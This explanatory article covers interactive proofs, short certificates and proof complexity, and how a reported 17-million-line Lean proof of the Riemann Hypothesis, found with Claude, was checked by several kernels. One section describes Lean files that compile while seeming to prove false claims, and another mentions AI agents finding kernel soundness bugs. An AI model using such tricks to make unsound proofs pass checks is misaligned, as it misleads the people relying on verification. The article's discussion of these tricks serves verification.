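# Interactive proofs as a way to check AI-generated mathematics that has no short certificate

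## What is a short certificate, and which claims seem to have none?

An interactive proof is a protocol that lets a *verifier* with little computing power establish a claim by questioning a powerful *prover* that it does not trust. László Babai introduced the idea in 1985, as did Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff independently. They worked in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, and their prover was a theoretical one that had unlimited computing power and could lie.

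*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model searches for a proof or a counterexample, and human experts or a formal verification tool then check what it found. The checker usually doesn't have to question the model, because it can go through the proof the model produced. Interactive proofs are for claims where the prover has no short certificate to give the checker.

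### Certificates and the class NP

A *certificate* is a written string that lets a verifier confirm a claim quickly without further help. Martin's *NP-completeness* gives the example of the claim that 437,669 is composite. Testing the primes in order takes a hundred divisions to find a factor, 541, but someone who already has 541 can confirm the claim with a single division, because 437,669 = 541 × 809. Martin's checking program takes a number *s* and a proposed factor *t*, and accepts exactly when *t* is greater than 1, less than *s*, and divides *s*. If *s* is prime, no *t* will pass. The certificate is never longer than the claim, because a *t* that passes never has more digits than *s*.

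NP (short for "nondeterministic polynomial time") is the class of problems that have certificates like this. A problem here means a family of yes-or-no questions, one for each input *x*, and *L* stands for the set of inputs whose answer is yes. The problem is in NP if there are a polynomial *q* and a polynomial-time checking program *V* such that

$$x \in L \iff \text{some string } w \text{ has } |w| \le q(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w) = 1.$$

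The bars denote length. "Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, whereas 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every such power. A certificate is "short" if its length is polynomial in the length of the claim. The definition doesn't limit how much work it takes to find *w*.

It can be hard to tell whether a family of claims has short certificates. Claims that a number is prime do have them, even though each one rules out every possible factor at once. A Pratt certificate for a prime *p* lists the prime factors of *p* − 1, then recursively does the same for each of those primes, and the whole tree takes only about (log *p*)² bits. The certificate is fast to check, but producing it requires factoring *p* − 1 and possibly other large numbers, which may be very slow.

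Formal proofs are also certificates. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, point out that the claim "statement *S* has a proof of at most *n* symbols" in a fixed formal system, such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, is in NP if the allowed running time is polynomial in *n*. The proof itself is the certificate, and a program can check it line by line, whatever *S* is about. Lean, for example, is a proof assistant, software in which people or AI models write proofs in a formal language and which checks every step. Any Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be a certificate that a program could check without asking whoever wrote it any questions. So a theorem with a formal proof of manageable length needs no interactive proof, provided that somebody has found the formal proof.

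A short proof may still be hard to find. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss (2021) reproduces in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of *n* symbols. He thought it quite possible that a number of steps proportional to *n* or *n*² would be enough, and remarked that a machine could then take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic. This means it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Gödel's guess would therefore imply that P, the class of problems a program can solve in polynomial time, equals NP, which most complexity theorists don't believe.

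### Four kinds of claim beyond the easy ones

A propositional formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". If some assignment of truth values makes the formula true, that assignment is a short certificate of the fact. Now consider the opposite claim, that *no* assignment works. For

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor y) \land \lnot y$$

the check is easy: *y* has to be false, the first bracket then forces *x* to be true, and the second forces it to be false. But a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 10³⁰, and nobody knows a general way to rule them all out in a short text. Claims whose *denial* has a short certificate form the class coNP, and "this formula has no satisfying assignment" is the standard example. "This formula is a tautology", meaning true under every assignment, is the same kind of claim, because a formula is a tautology exactly when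 its negation has no satisfying assignment.

Counting looks harder still. The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of functions with numerical values, such as the number of assignments that satisfy a formula, so the comparison with NP concerns claims of the form "the count is *k*". A list of *k* satisfying assignments certifies that there are at least *k*, if *k* is small enough to list them, but it doesn't certify that there are no others. When *k* is zero, the claim is the coNP example again.

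PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A typical problem in the class is deciding who wins a game of bounded length, and Arora and Barak, in *Computational Complexity*, call optimum strategies for game-playing the essence of PSPACE. Suppose two players alternate for 40 moves with ten options at each. A complete winning strategy for the first player must include replies to 10²⁰ different sequences of moves by the opponent. A program can work out the winner while holding only one line of play in memory at a time, but it doesn't produce a document that would persuade anyone else of the result. Adi Shamir proved that PSPACE contains exactly the problems that interactive proofs can handle.

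NEXP allows certificates exponentially longer than the claim, and exponential time to check them. An example is the claim "Statement *S* has a proof of at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." Writing the bound takes 101 digits, but the proof might be 10¹⁰⁰ symbols long.

Nobody has proved that the claims in coNP, the exact counts or the claims in PSPACE lack short certificates, though researchers widely suspect that some do. The hardest problems in NEXP are known to lack them, because the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem shows that NEXP is strictly larger than NP.

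These classes describe families of problems, not single theorems. It isn't useful to call the Riemann Hypothesis "in coNP" or "outside NP", because it has one fixed answer and a program that only printed that answer would settle it instantly. Similarly, one particular formula with ten thousand variables might have a three-line proof that it is unsatisfiable, even if NP and coNP differ. If they do differ, that only means that, for any checking method and any polynomial bound on length, some unsatisfiable formulas in the family have no proof within the bound.

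### How long does a proof have to be?

Proof complexity, the branch of logic that measures the lengths of proofs, restates the question about NP and coNP as one about proofs. *Complexity of Propositional Proofs* defines a propositional proof system as a polynomial-time checker *V* that accepts at least one string as a proof of each tautology and no string as a proof of any other formula. The system is *polynomially bounded* if there is a constant *c* such that every tautology of length *m* has a proof of length at most *c·mᶜ*.

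The Cook–Reckhow theorem states that NP = coNP if and only if some propositional proof system is polynomially bounded. If such a system exists, its proofs are short certificates for tautologies, so the tautology problem is in NP. Every other problem in coNP reduces to that one, so all of coNP is in NP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then tautologies have short certificates, and the program that checks them is a polynomially bounded proof system.

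Under this definition, a proof can be any string that a fast program can check. Even set theory counts as a proof system, if it is sound, because a fast program can check a set-theoretic proof that a formula is a tautology. So if NP and coNP differ, some tautologies have no short proofs even in set theory, and switching to a stronger formal language won't give all of them short proofs. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional propositional proof system is polynomially bounded.

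For a particular family of formulas, though, the choice of system can matter enormously. The classic example is the pigeonhole principle: if *n* pigeons sit in *n* − 1 boxes, some box holds at least two. To express its negation in propositional logic, let *x*ᵢⱼ mean "pigeon *i* is in box *j*", and write a formula stating that every pigeon has a box and no two pigeons share one. The formula is roughly *n*³ long and is unsatisfiable.

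*Resolution* is a simple system for refuting such formulas. It works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". From "*A* or *x*" and "*B* or not *x*" it derives "*A* or *B*", and it finishes when it reaches the empty clause, a contradiction. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole formulas is not bounded by any polynomial. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, describe Haken's result as superpolynomial and credit later authors with exponential bounds, but Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, attributes an exponential bound to Haken.

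*Lower Bounds for Resolution* (Worrell, 2024) gives a compact version of the argument, showing that a refutation needs at least 2^(*n*/21) clauses. The proof first rewrites each clause so that it mentions only positive facts of the form "pigeon *i* is in box *j*". Suppose a refutation has *ℓ* long clauses, where a long clause is one with at least *n*²/8 variables. There are fewer than *n*² variables, so some variable must occur in at least an eighth of the long clauses. The proof permanently assigns that pigeon to that box. This removes every clause containing the variable and leaves a refutation for *n* − 1 pigeons with at most 7*ℓ*/8 long clauses. After *n*/4 rounds there are 3*n*/4 pigeons and at most (7/8)^(*n*/4) · *ℓ* long clauses. But Worrell also proves that any refutation for 3*n*/4 pigeons contains a clause with at least *n*²/8 variables, because some clause in the refutation depends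 on between a third and two thirds of the pigeons. At least one long clause therefore remains, so *ℓ* must be at least (8/7)^(*n*/4), which is more than 2^(*n*/21).

Frege systems are the textbook calculi, with a handful of axiom schemes and the rule that *A* together with "*A* implies *B*" yields *B*. Their lines can be arbitrary formulas, which makes short proofs of the pigeonhole principle possible. Cook and Reckhow had found polynomial-size proofs in *extended* Frege systems, which also allow abbreviations. Writing those abbreviations out in full made the proofs exponentially long, and for some years nobody knew anything better for plain Frege systems. Buss then found polynomial-size proofs in plain Frege systems, "contrary to expectations". He built compact formulas that add binary numbers, and used them to show that the number of occupied boxes rises with each new pigeon until it exceeds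 the number of boxes available. Later, in *Quasipolynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, Buss (2015) showed that even the original Cook–Reckhow argument can be carried out in plain Frege systems with much less than exponential growth.

A proof of polynomial length can still be too long to be practical. Buss did not try to optimise his proofs and gave *n*²⁰ as a sample bound on their size, which comes to 10²⁰ symbols for ten pigeons. Ignoring constant factors, Worrell's lower bound for resolution doesn't exceed *n*²⁰ until there are about 5,200 pigeons. Complexity classes describe how proof length grows as inputs get larger, so someone checking a single claim also needs to consider the actual length.

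### Short, unreadable and unknown proofs

If a claim has a short proof and the prover has it, the verifier can check it directly, and interaction adds nothing. A short proof can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved that finding a resolution refutation is NP-hard even if it may be polynomially longer than the shortest one. This is a difficulty for the prover, since the verifier can still check a short proof easily once it is found.

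In other cases a proof exists but is too long to read. A finite alphabet allows only finitely many proofs of up to *N* symbols, and a system that includes ordinary arithmetic has infinitely many theorems. So for every *N*, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proofs are longer than *N*. *Long and short proofs* credits this observation to Norwood. Some of these theorems can be stated briefly. Buss discusses the sentence "arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most *n* symbols". Pavel Pudlák showed that, under a suitable formalisation, the length of the shortest proof of this sentence within arithmetic grows at least as fast as *n*/(log *n*)² and no faster than *n*, up to constant factors. A computer could check the proof when *n* is a million. When *n* is 10¹⁰⁰, the sentence still fits on one line, but its proof needs something like 10⁹⁵ symbols.

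Whether a proof is too long also depends on the axioms here. Second-order arithmetic proves that first-order arithmetic is consistent, and the sentence about 10¹⁰⁰ symbols then follows in a few steps. In 1936 Gödel claimed, without publishing a proof, that each move to a higher order of arithmetic shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. Logicians later proved this for length measured in symbols.

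In the remaining case, nobody knows a proof of feasible length, and one may or may not exist. The pigeonhole formulas were in this position for plain Frege systems until Buss found his proofs in 1987. A prover can have established that such a claim is true, for instance by searching an entire game or trying every assignment, and still have nothing to give the verifier except the bare claim.

### What an interactive proof has to guarantee

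The formal definition makes no assumption about the prover's honesty. An interactive proof system for a problem *L* fixes the format and order of the messages between a prover *P* and a verifier *V*. The verifier runs in polynomial time and may toss coins. The number of messages is polynomial in the length of the claim *x*, and the prover may do any amount of computation. In the version that Shu and colleagues use, the system must have two properties. *Completeness* means that some prover *P* can get true claims accepted:

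$$\text{for every } x \in L: \quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after interacting with } P] \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c.$$

*Soundness* means that no prover *P*\* whatsoever can get false ones accepted, except with small probability:

$$\text{for every } P^* \text{ and every } x \notin L: \quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after interacting with } P^*] \le \varepsilon_s.$$

Both constants must be at most 1/3. The *soundness error* is the largest probability with which the verifier can accept a false claim. Completeness requires only one capable, honest prover, but soundness must hold for every prover, including those that lie, ignore the protocol or have unlimited computing power. The probability in the soundness bound is taken over the verifier's own coin tosses, so the bound doesn't depend on who built the prover or how it reasons.

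A protocol with a soundness error of 1/3 would be useless in practice, but repetition shrinks the error quickly. If an honest prover always succeeds, the verifier can run the protocol 20 times with fresh coin tosses and accept only if every run succeeds. This reduces the soundness error to (1/3)²⁰, about 3 in ten billion. In the benchmark that Shu and colleagues built to test AI models as provers, the soundness error is at most 2⁻²³, about one in eight million.

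NP is the simplest case of this definition. The prover sends a single message, the certificate, and the verifier checks it without using randomness, so both error constants are zero. For example, a prover can convince the verifier that 437,669 is composite by sending the factor 541, but no message would convince the verifier that a prime number is composite.

Lean and similar systems are also called "interactive theorem provers", so they are easily confused with interactive proof systems. In Lean, the interaction happens while someone is *writing* the proof. The author tries a step, the software shows what remains to be proved, and the author tries another. The result is an ordinary file that can be checked without further interaction or randomness. In an interactive proof system, the exchange of messages *is* the check. The word "prover" also has a different meaning. In "interactive theorem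 prover" it refers to the software, but in an interactive proof system it refers to whoever supplies the proof. In that sense, the prover is the person or AI model that wrote the Lean file, and the verifier is Lean's kernel, the small part of the software that checks each logical step.

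## How are very long AI-written proofs checked now?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. That same day, two independently written programs checked the whole proof and accepted it. They worked in essentially the same way that Lean checks a one-line proof.

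### How Lean checks a proof

Sonny, who writes for the small website Go Check Yourself, gives an example of a complete and honest Lean file in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
#print axioms demo_honest
```

`demo_honest` is only a name. The *formal statement*, between the colon and `:=`, is the exact claim that the file proves. The *proof term*, after `:=`, is an expression that serves as evidence for the statement. Here the term is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

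Since `rfl` only proves statements of the form *a* = *a*, the kernel has to find out whether 2 + 2 and 4 are the same thing. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation *S*, so 2 is *S*(*S*(0)). It defines addition by two rules, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + *S*(*m*) = *S*(*n* + *m*). The kernel can therefore compute

$$2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.$$

Both sides evaluate to the same number, so the kernel accepts the theorem. (In practice it uses a faster routine for whole-number arithmetic.) If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the two sides would differ and the kernel would reject `rfl`.

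Larger proofs are trees of such terms. A proof of "*A* implies *B*" is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. When someone applies this function to a term, the kernel checks that the term proves *A*. People usually write short commands, called tactics, and Lean generates the terms from them. A faulty tactic may generate a bad term, but the kernel should reject it, so correctness depends on the kernel and not on the much larger body of software around it.

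The second line of the file lists the *axioms* that the theorem depends on, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. This theorem needs none. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes equivalent objects equal once they have been grouped into classes, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. The command also shows whether a proof relies on axioms its authors declared themselves or on `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile.

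The kernel has to go through the whole term, so its running time grows with the length of the proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports that a recent kernel called con-leche checks all of Mathlib, the community's main library of formal mathematics, in about 100 seconds using eight parallel threads. But even a term as short as `rfl` can be slow to check, because the kernel may have to do an enormous calculation to work out the two sides of the equation.

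### Files that compile without proving what they seem to

Sonny's honest example is one of seven tiny files that Lean builds without errors. Five of the others appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the sixth appears to prove that 1 is prime. Two of the tricks use an extra axiom or a placeholder, which shows up in the axiom list. Another makes Lean skip the kernel, so running the kernel separately catches it. The remaining three change the definitions or types behind familiar symbols, and they pass every automated kernel check, so someone has to read the definitions to notice them.

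This matters more now that AI models write so much Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. The post argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs some tests first, and that in many cases nobody has yet run those tests systematically.

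The kernel can have bugs too. The serious kind, a *soundness bug*, would let it accept a proof of something false. De Moura describes AI agents as very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the kernel, and he published two postmortems on kernel bugs in August 2026. Lean's developers responded by shipping four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Programs written separately, perhaps in different languages, are unlikely to share the same error.

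Con-leche goes further and comes with a formal proof that anything it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that set theory contains objects that make all of it true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

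The compiler or runtime that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a fault. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, producing con-ron, and then used a verification tool to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have exactly the same fault. Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, but a false theorem would now be accepted only if several unlikely failures happened at once.

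### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

For complex numbers *s* with real part above 1, the Riemann zeta function ζ(*s*) is the sum of 1/*n*ˢ over all positive whole numbers *n*. It extends naturally to every other complex number except 1. Its zeros are closely tied to how the primes are distributed. It has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the others have real part ½.

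Alpöge published the Lean files with a four-page announcement but no ordinary write-up of the argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he said a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives the size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The files prove five main theorems, including the Riemann Hypothesis and its analogue for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which generalise ζ.

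Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran a series of checks the same day and put the logs online. The results below come from his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), as of 22:05 UTC.

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Whether Lean can build all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Axiom list | What the five theorems take for granted | The three standard axioms only |
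| Kernel replay | Every compiled file, again, with Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
| nanoda | The whole exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The whole exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Every compiled file | All accepted, five of them after a rerun |

The "exported proof" is a plain data file containing the proof terms and the definitions they use. It is 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed. Exporting improves security because a data file can't run programs. Lean source code can run them while it compiles, and a malicious author might use that to interfere with the check.

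The times in the table leave out the slowest step, which is turning the source into proof terms. Compiling the files took 21 hours on a high-end rented machine, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Checking took little computation by comparison. Con-leche used at most three and a half hours of processor time, summed over all 64 threads, and nanoda used at most 37 hours. The five files that lean4lean had to rerun contain proof steps that require the kernel to do a calculation, and these calculations exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps. The files passed with a higher limit.

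Some checks did not finish that day. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. The table shows a newer version of con-leche that does support it. Lean's official kernel runs on a single thread, and its pass over the full export was still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). This gap matters less because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately in the replay.

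By then, the Lean and Mathlib communities had published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They list the official kernel and con-ron among the checkers that had checked the export, so somebody other than Sutherland presumably completed those runs. They give no running times. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same export.

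That repetition is useful because Claude helped find the proof and was also involved in checking it. Claude had written con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks. But he published file hashes and instructions so that anyone can repeat the checks, and Claude's work on con-leche does not affect nanoda's result.

### Is it the right statement?

A kernel only confirms that a term proves the formal statement it comes with. For the Riemann Hypothesis that statement was already part of Mathlib, under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. In ordinary notation it reads

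$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because a Lean function must return a value for every input, including 1, where the true zeta function has none. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that brought this theory into Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. So neither Alpöge nor Claude had to draft the statement for this proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

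A dishonest author could still define something else under the same name. To rule this out, the community wrote a "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems with `sorry` in place of their proofs. Two separately written programs, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, found that these statements match the ones that Alpöge's files prove. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones. It is harder in general to check that a formal statement captures what mathematicians mean by an informal one, but this statement is short enough to read.

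### Accepted, but hardly understood

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on his university's servers and found no errors. He has also begun to write the argument out for human readers, and posted a 265-page second draft on 22 November (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The draft derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

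*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), written by other readers of the proof, divides the argument into 14 components. One hard estimate bounds certain sums over primes from one side, throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. Standard analysis then shows that a zero to the right of the line Re(*s*) = ½ would break the bound, and a known symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros to the left. These readers had two kernels check this deduction from the estimate to the hypothesis on its own. The estimate itself rests on a much larger body of arithmetic, which the kernels accepted as part of the complete proof but which the readers have only partly checked piece by piece.

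HeadTopics reports that Alpöge has acknowledged that the proof uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand. Only one of the source files contains any comments, so they do little to explain the proof. This doesn't make the kernels' checks less reliable, because checking a step doesn't depend on knowing its purpose. But it does mean that mathematicians have so far learned little from the proof beyond the fact that the theorem is true.

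The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute considers an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have then passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. A proof that exists only as Lean files doesn't yet meet the first condition.

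### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

The proof was far longer than it needed to be. According to a count reported by IT之家, only 6.6% of it belongs to the final argument. Most of the rest builds mathematical theory that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers tried to shrink the proof by deleting everything the main theorems never use, but found that this would remove only about 8%, and they never got the trimmed version to compile.

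On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems that he had produced with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 of the original's length. A second edition, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines. Sernau explained that he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then compressed the result. Some parts needed new arguments. An ordinary 12-core computer can build the new version in an hour or two if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

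Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, including con-ron, and all six accepted it. The whole run took five hours. No mathematician has read this version in full either, according to IT之家, and no paper accompanies it.

The length of the first proof found is only an upper limit on how long a proof has to be, and here rewriting lowered that limit by a factor of more than 200 within five days. AI-written Lean can be long even when the mathematics is familiar. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the startup Axiom Math had its AI agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into Lean. The translation came to about 16 million lines, more than 2,000 for each page.

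### Longer proofs from SAT solvers

Computers were checking much longer proofs years before this. A SAT solver is a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a propositional formula. If there are none, a modern solver can write out a proof of this.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used this to settle a question about colouring numbers. Can one colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour? The numbers up to 7,824 allow such a colouring, but the numbers up to 7,825 do not. To express the problem as a formula, let *x*ₙ mean "*n* is red". The triple 3, 4, 5 then contributes

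$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5) \land (\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor \lnot x_5),$$

which requires at least one red number and at least one blue one. Every other triple contributes two clauses of the same form.

The two halves of the answer have certificates of very different sizes. A valid colouring of the first 7,824 numbers takes one bit per number, which is less than a kilobyte in all. The proof that no colouring of the first 7,825 numbers works takes almost 200 terabytes, about 3,200 times the size of the exported Riemann Hypothesis proof.

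That proof is in a format called DRAT, which is essentially a very long list of clauses. A small example shows how a checker deals with it. Take the unsatisfiable formula

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor y) \land (x \lor \lnot y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y).$$

The first line of a proof might add the clause "*y*". To check it, the checker sets *y* to false. The first bracket then forces *x* to be true and the second forces it to be false, so *y* must be true and the clause can be added. The second line is the empty clause, which represents a contradiction. With *y* true, the third bracket forces *x* to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, which completes the proof. DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

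Few people can store 200 terabytes, so Heule, Kullmann and Marek published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof and check it. Reconstructing the proof takes extra computing time because it repeats much of the solver's work.

Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2018) gives a proof ten times as large, at about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). It shows that 160 is the largest *n* for which the numbers 1 to *n* can be coloured with five colours so that no *a* + *b* = *c* has all three numbers in the same colour. Heule certified the proof with a checker that had itself been formally verified, much as con-leche has been.

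### Where reading the whole proof stops working

Alpöge's proof is long, but it is a certificate in the same sense as the factor 541 of 437,669. Once the export existed, a checker needed only the file and did not have to ask Claude anything.

Con-leche read the export at about 300 megabytes a second. At that speed, a 2-petabyte proof would take about two and a half months, which is slow but feasible, and the work can be divided among many machines. This is only a rough comparison because SAT proofs use another format.

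In the 40-move game, each player makes 20 moves with ten options at each. A written winning strategy, at one byte for each of its 10²⁰ replies, would fill 100 exabytes, 50,000 times the size of the Schur proof. At con-leche's pace, reading it would take about 10,000 years. A million machines could cut that to four days, but someone would still have to write and store the strategy. Ten more moves for each player would multiply the size and reading time by ten billion. The sentence about the consistency of arithmetic with *n* = 10¹⁰⁰ needs a proof within arithmetic of something like 10⁹⁵ symbols, which no number of machines could check.

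Neither faster kernels nor proof formats that let a checker read only a few places in the proof can fix this, because the prover must still write out the whole proof.

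## How can random questions replace a written proof?

A prover that has worked through an entire game can't hand over its winning strategy, but can answer questions about it. If the verifier picks the questions at random, a few correct answers can be convincing, because a prover with a false claim can't prepare for every possible question. Two papers at the same 1985 conference formalized this idea.

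### Two papers from 1985

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) compares an NP proof to one written in a book, and an interactive proof to one explained in class. A lecturer only has to answer the questions that students ask, while a writer has to answer every possible question in advance.

Their verifier can also ask questions and toss coins to choose them. Asking questions doesn't help without the coins, because a powerful prover can predict every question and write down the whole exchange as an ordinary certificate. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson add in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that a verifier that never accepts a false claim can't go beyond NP either, because any exchange it accepts becomes a certificate once someone writes down the coin tosses with it. So a protocol for claims outside NP must have some chance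 of accepting a false claim.

An early example comes from modular arithmetic. Among the remainders on division by 7, the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4 (for example, 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2). Suppose a prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier picks a random nonzero *r*, tosses a coin, and sends either *r*² or 3*r*². The first is always 1, 2 or 4 and the second is 3, 5 or 6, so the prover can tell which one it received. If the prover had made the same claim about 2, which is a square, *r*² and 2*r*² would both be random squares, and the prover could only guess.

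Anyone can list the squares modulo 7, but for a large composite modulus, nobody knows a fast way to recognise squares without factoring the modulus. As Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge, however, the factorisation is a short certificate, so this example is still in NP.

László Babai wanted a proof system only slightly stronger than NP for some questions about groups of matrices that nobody knew how to place in NP. His verifier is King Arthur, who tosses coins, and his prover is the wizard Merlin, whose abilities Arthur recognises but whose word he doesn't trust. Babai and Moran (1988) consider randomness the crucial new ingredient and interaction a side effect that isn't necessarily desirable. Their example is a 300-digit number that passes 1,000 random primality tests, each of which would expose a composite number more than half the time. A composite number would pass them all with probability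 below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Babai and Moran would trust that the number is prime more than they would trust the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof took over 5,000 pages.

The two papers differ on whether the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses. Arthur's coins are *public*, so Merlin sees every toss. Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier keep its coins *hidden*, which they believed made it possible to prove strictly more.

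### Showing that two graphs differ

Goldreich and colleagues found a protocol for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic, a problem that nobody has placed in NP. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the vertices of one can turn it into the other, and such a relabelling is a short certificate that they are isomorphic. They are *not* isomorphic if no relabelling works, and for graphs with 1,000 vertices there are 1,000! possible relabellings, a number with 2,568 digits.

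Some non-isomorphic graphs differ in an obvious way, such as in their number of edges, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

The protocol is easiest to follow on small graphs. Both of these have vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 and three edges:

- Graph *A* is a triangle with an isolated vertex. Its edges are 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3.
- Graph *B* is a path. Its edges are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4.

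The prover claims that *A* and *B* are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose *A* or *B*. Suppose it chooses *B*.
2. It relabels the vertices at random. Suppose 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 4, and 4 becomes 2. The edges of *B* are now 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4.
3. It sends the prover this new list of edges, and nothing else, and asks which graph it started from.
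4. It compares the answer with its coin and rejects the claim if they differ.

In this case the prover sees that the three edges don't form a triangle, so it answers *B*. With larger graphs it may have to try every relabelling, but if the claim is true it will always find the right answer, because no graph can be isomorphic to both *A* and *B* unless they are isomorphic to each other.

Now suppose the claim is false. Replace *A* with another path, *C*, whose edges are 1–3, 2–3 and 2–4. Whether the verifier starts from *B* or *C*, the 24 ways to relabel the four vertices produce each of the 12 possible paths on the labels 1 to 4 exactly twice. The verifier therefore sends each path with probability 1/12, whichever graph it chose. The message contains no information about the coin, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time.

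One round is therefore weak evidence, so the verifier repeats it with fresh coins and relabellings. After 20 rounds, a prover with a false claim survives with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one in a million. A prover with a true claim still passes every time.

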